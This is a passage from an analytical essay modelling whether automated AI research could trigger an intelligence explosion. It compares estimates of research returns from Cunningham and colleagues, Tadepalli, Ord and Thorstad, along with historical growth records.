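Near the threshold, differences in r take a while to show. An r of 1.5 and an r of 0.75 lead to very different futures in the long run, but the first 16-fold improvement takes a little over three years at 1.5 and a little over five at 0.75. For the next few years, the length of the first doubling may matter as much as r.

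The middle row is also less natural than it looks. Yudkowsky recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2001 why Moore's law should stay on its usual curve once machines far smarter than people were designing the chips. Kurzweil suggested that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving them. That requires r to be exactly 1, and the history of chips gives no evidence of such a coincidence.

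A large burst of progress is possible even when r is well below 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, one leading developer's computers could run AI systems equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, if those systems needed about as much computing as today's. Such companies now employ thousands. With a λ of 0.75, a thousandfold increase in effort would at first make progress about 180 times as fast. With the economy's β of 2.4, that speedup would disappear after four and a half doublings, when the technology would be 23 times better. This estimate ignores the computers that researchers need for experiments, which would not multiply a thousandfold, so the real burst would be smaller.

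### How strong the loop is today

People still do much of the work in AI research, so the feedback loop is weaker now than it would be if AI did everything. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI training raises the index by about 4.5 points. They take r to be 1, so acceleration can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort, which means each point would have to add about 15%.

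Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about half, and the acceleration dies out unless companies keep adding people and computers.

This conclusion could easily be wrong. The r of 1 comes from assuming that efficiency and research inputs both grow threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole model development process. If inputs still grow threefold, the highest estimate lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% a point, which the current 9% would already exceed, while the lowest raises it to about 42%. The 9% figure also seems to be rising. The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic is consistent with a strengthening loop, but AI companies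 were adding staff and computers at the same time, so it doesn't show that the loop would sustain itself without them.

A loop could also exceed the threshold for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and eliminating its computing entirely would cut the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can easily check whether a change works, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models. AI might therefore get much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at the broader skills that most of the economy pays for.

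### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects to treating research ability as a single quantity. If enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so models two kinds of progress separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing.

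A software-driven explosion, with a fixed number of computers and people, requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI eventually needs almost no computing for its own tasks, but progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, so a laboratory that can run 1,000 AI researchers doesn't get the work of 2,000 by letting them do more kinds of work.

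Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizons. The lengths of METR's tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If 40% of the work still required people, one doubling would reduce that to 16% and a second to about 6%. Tadepalli attributes slightly under half of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing.

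The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1. METR's newer figure of a doubling every 3.6 months would raise the capability return to about 4.1, but this makes little difference because the lower return sets the limit.

To allow for errors in the data, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. The rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

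Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates. A central estimate of 1.07 with wide errors on both sides will produce a figure close to 50%. The model also leaves out two things that could change the answer. A shortage of computers for experiments would make an explosion harder, and AI that judged what to study better than any human researcher would make it easier.

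### Can growth really reach infinity?

The formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI immediately sped up work on the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity by a definite date.

If every cycle of AI improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite, however quickly the gains per cycle increase. Growth can become infinite within a limited period only if cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into it. For example, if the first cycle takes 18 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit within 36 months. Cycles of 1, 1/2,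 1/3 and 1/4 of a month and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to fit into any limited period, because their total length grows without limit.

If no cycle in the Moore's law example can be shorter than a month, the first five doublings take about 35 months. Computers are then 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed doubles every month. They never reach infinite speed, but after four years they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start, so ruling out infinite speed offers little reassurance.

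Growth can also stay faster than exponential indefinitely without becoming infinite. If a system improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, and 10 percentage points more each month after that, it is about 310 times better after a year, and its level is still finite on every later date. Ord argues that this kind of growth is the default when cycles have a minimum length and each brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Many economic models exclude it because any faster-than-exponential growth in their equations eventually becomes infinite.

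An AI can already rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better way to train models takes months to develop and test, and a new generation of chip-printing machines can take decades. Ord expects the fastest of these improvement cycles to run out of gains quickly if the slower ones make no progress. He considers it plausible that progress would begin at its human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the cycles, settle into a much faster exponential and then level off. The acceleration to a faster exponential looks a lot like one of Hanson's jumps between growth modes.

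### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that its intelligence would then grow exponentially or faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than people's. He considers that claim extraordinary and thinks its supporters have not provided the extraordinary evidence it needs.

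Thorstad is most convincing on whether rapid growth would last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement.

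Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics, since returns measured over a limited range neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that λ − β starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling, as problems get harder more quickly. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six take about 10.1, 9.1, 8.8, 9.1, 10.1 and 12 months. Anyone who measured only the first four would see steady acceleration, but the later doublings slow down until the seventh takes as long as the first.

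Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is less decisive. He cites Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, and a fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He adds, correctly, that using AI researchers doesn't solve the problem, because the easy discoveries run out whoever does the research. But this shows only that β is above 0. The loop fades if β is above λ, and for chips β was far below λ.

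He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Computing power for chess has grown exponentially while ratings have risen linearly. But chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord points out, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. We therefore can't use the chess record to determine whether returns are too low for an explosion.

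Bottlenecks and physical limits are better grounds for doubt, because any real process eventually meets them, but how much AI could improve before it does is an open question. Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about faster economic growth, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. His arguments are much weaker against a temporary tenfold speed-up, which, as Ord notes, would fit a decade of ordinary AI progress into each year.

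### What human history says about r for AI

History contains one long-running loop of this kind, between population and technology, which Kremer modeled. Its acceleration ended when richer parents began to have fewer children, so such a loop can stop accelerating even if ideas are no harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar loop that AI could form through money, in which better systems earn revenue that buys more computers. Together with the software loop, this could sustain an acceleration that neither would sustain alone, but the revenue loop would be slower than the software loop and depends on supplies of chips and power.

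Modern records can't settle whether r for AI is above 1, because r is about 0.3 for the whole economy and 5 for chips. They are better evidence of how long high returns can last. High returns in chips lasted through about 21 doublings, which is evidence that high returns don't have to fade early. Total factor productivity has doubled less than twice since 1930, so the economy's r of 0.3 is weak evidence of what would happen over ten doublings.

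All of these records also describe the effect of adding people to a field, since nobody could make the existing researchers think twice as fast. Faster researchers would duplicate less of one another's work than extra ones do, so λ might be close to 1 for them. Raising λ from 0.75 to 1 would increase r for the whole economy from 0.31 to only 0.42, still far below the threshold, but would increase Tadepalli's estimate for AI software from 1.07 to about 1.4. Whether the software loop sustains itself could therefore depend on whether better AI mainly provides more researchers or faster ones, and human history offers almost no evidence about the effect of faster researchers.
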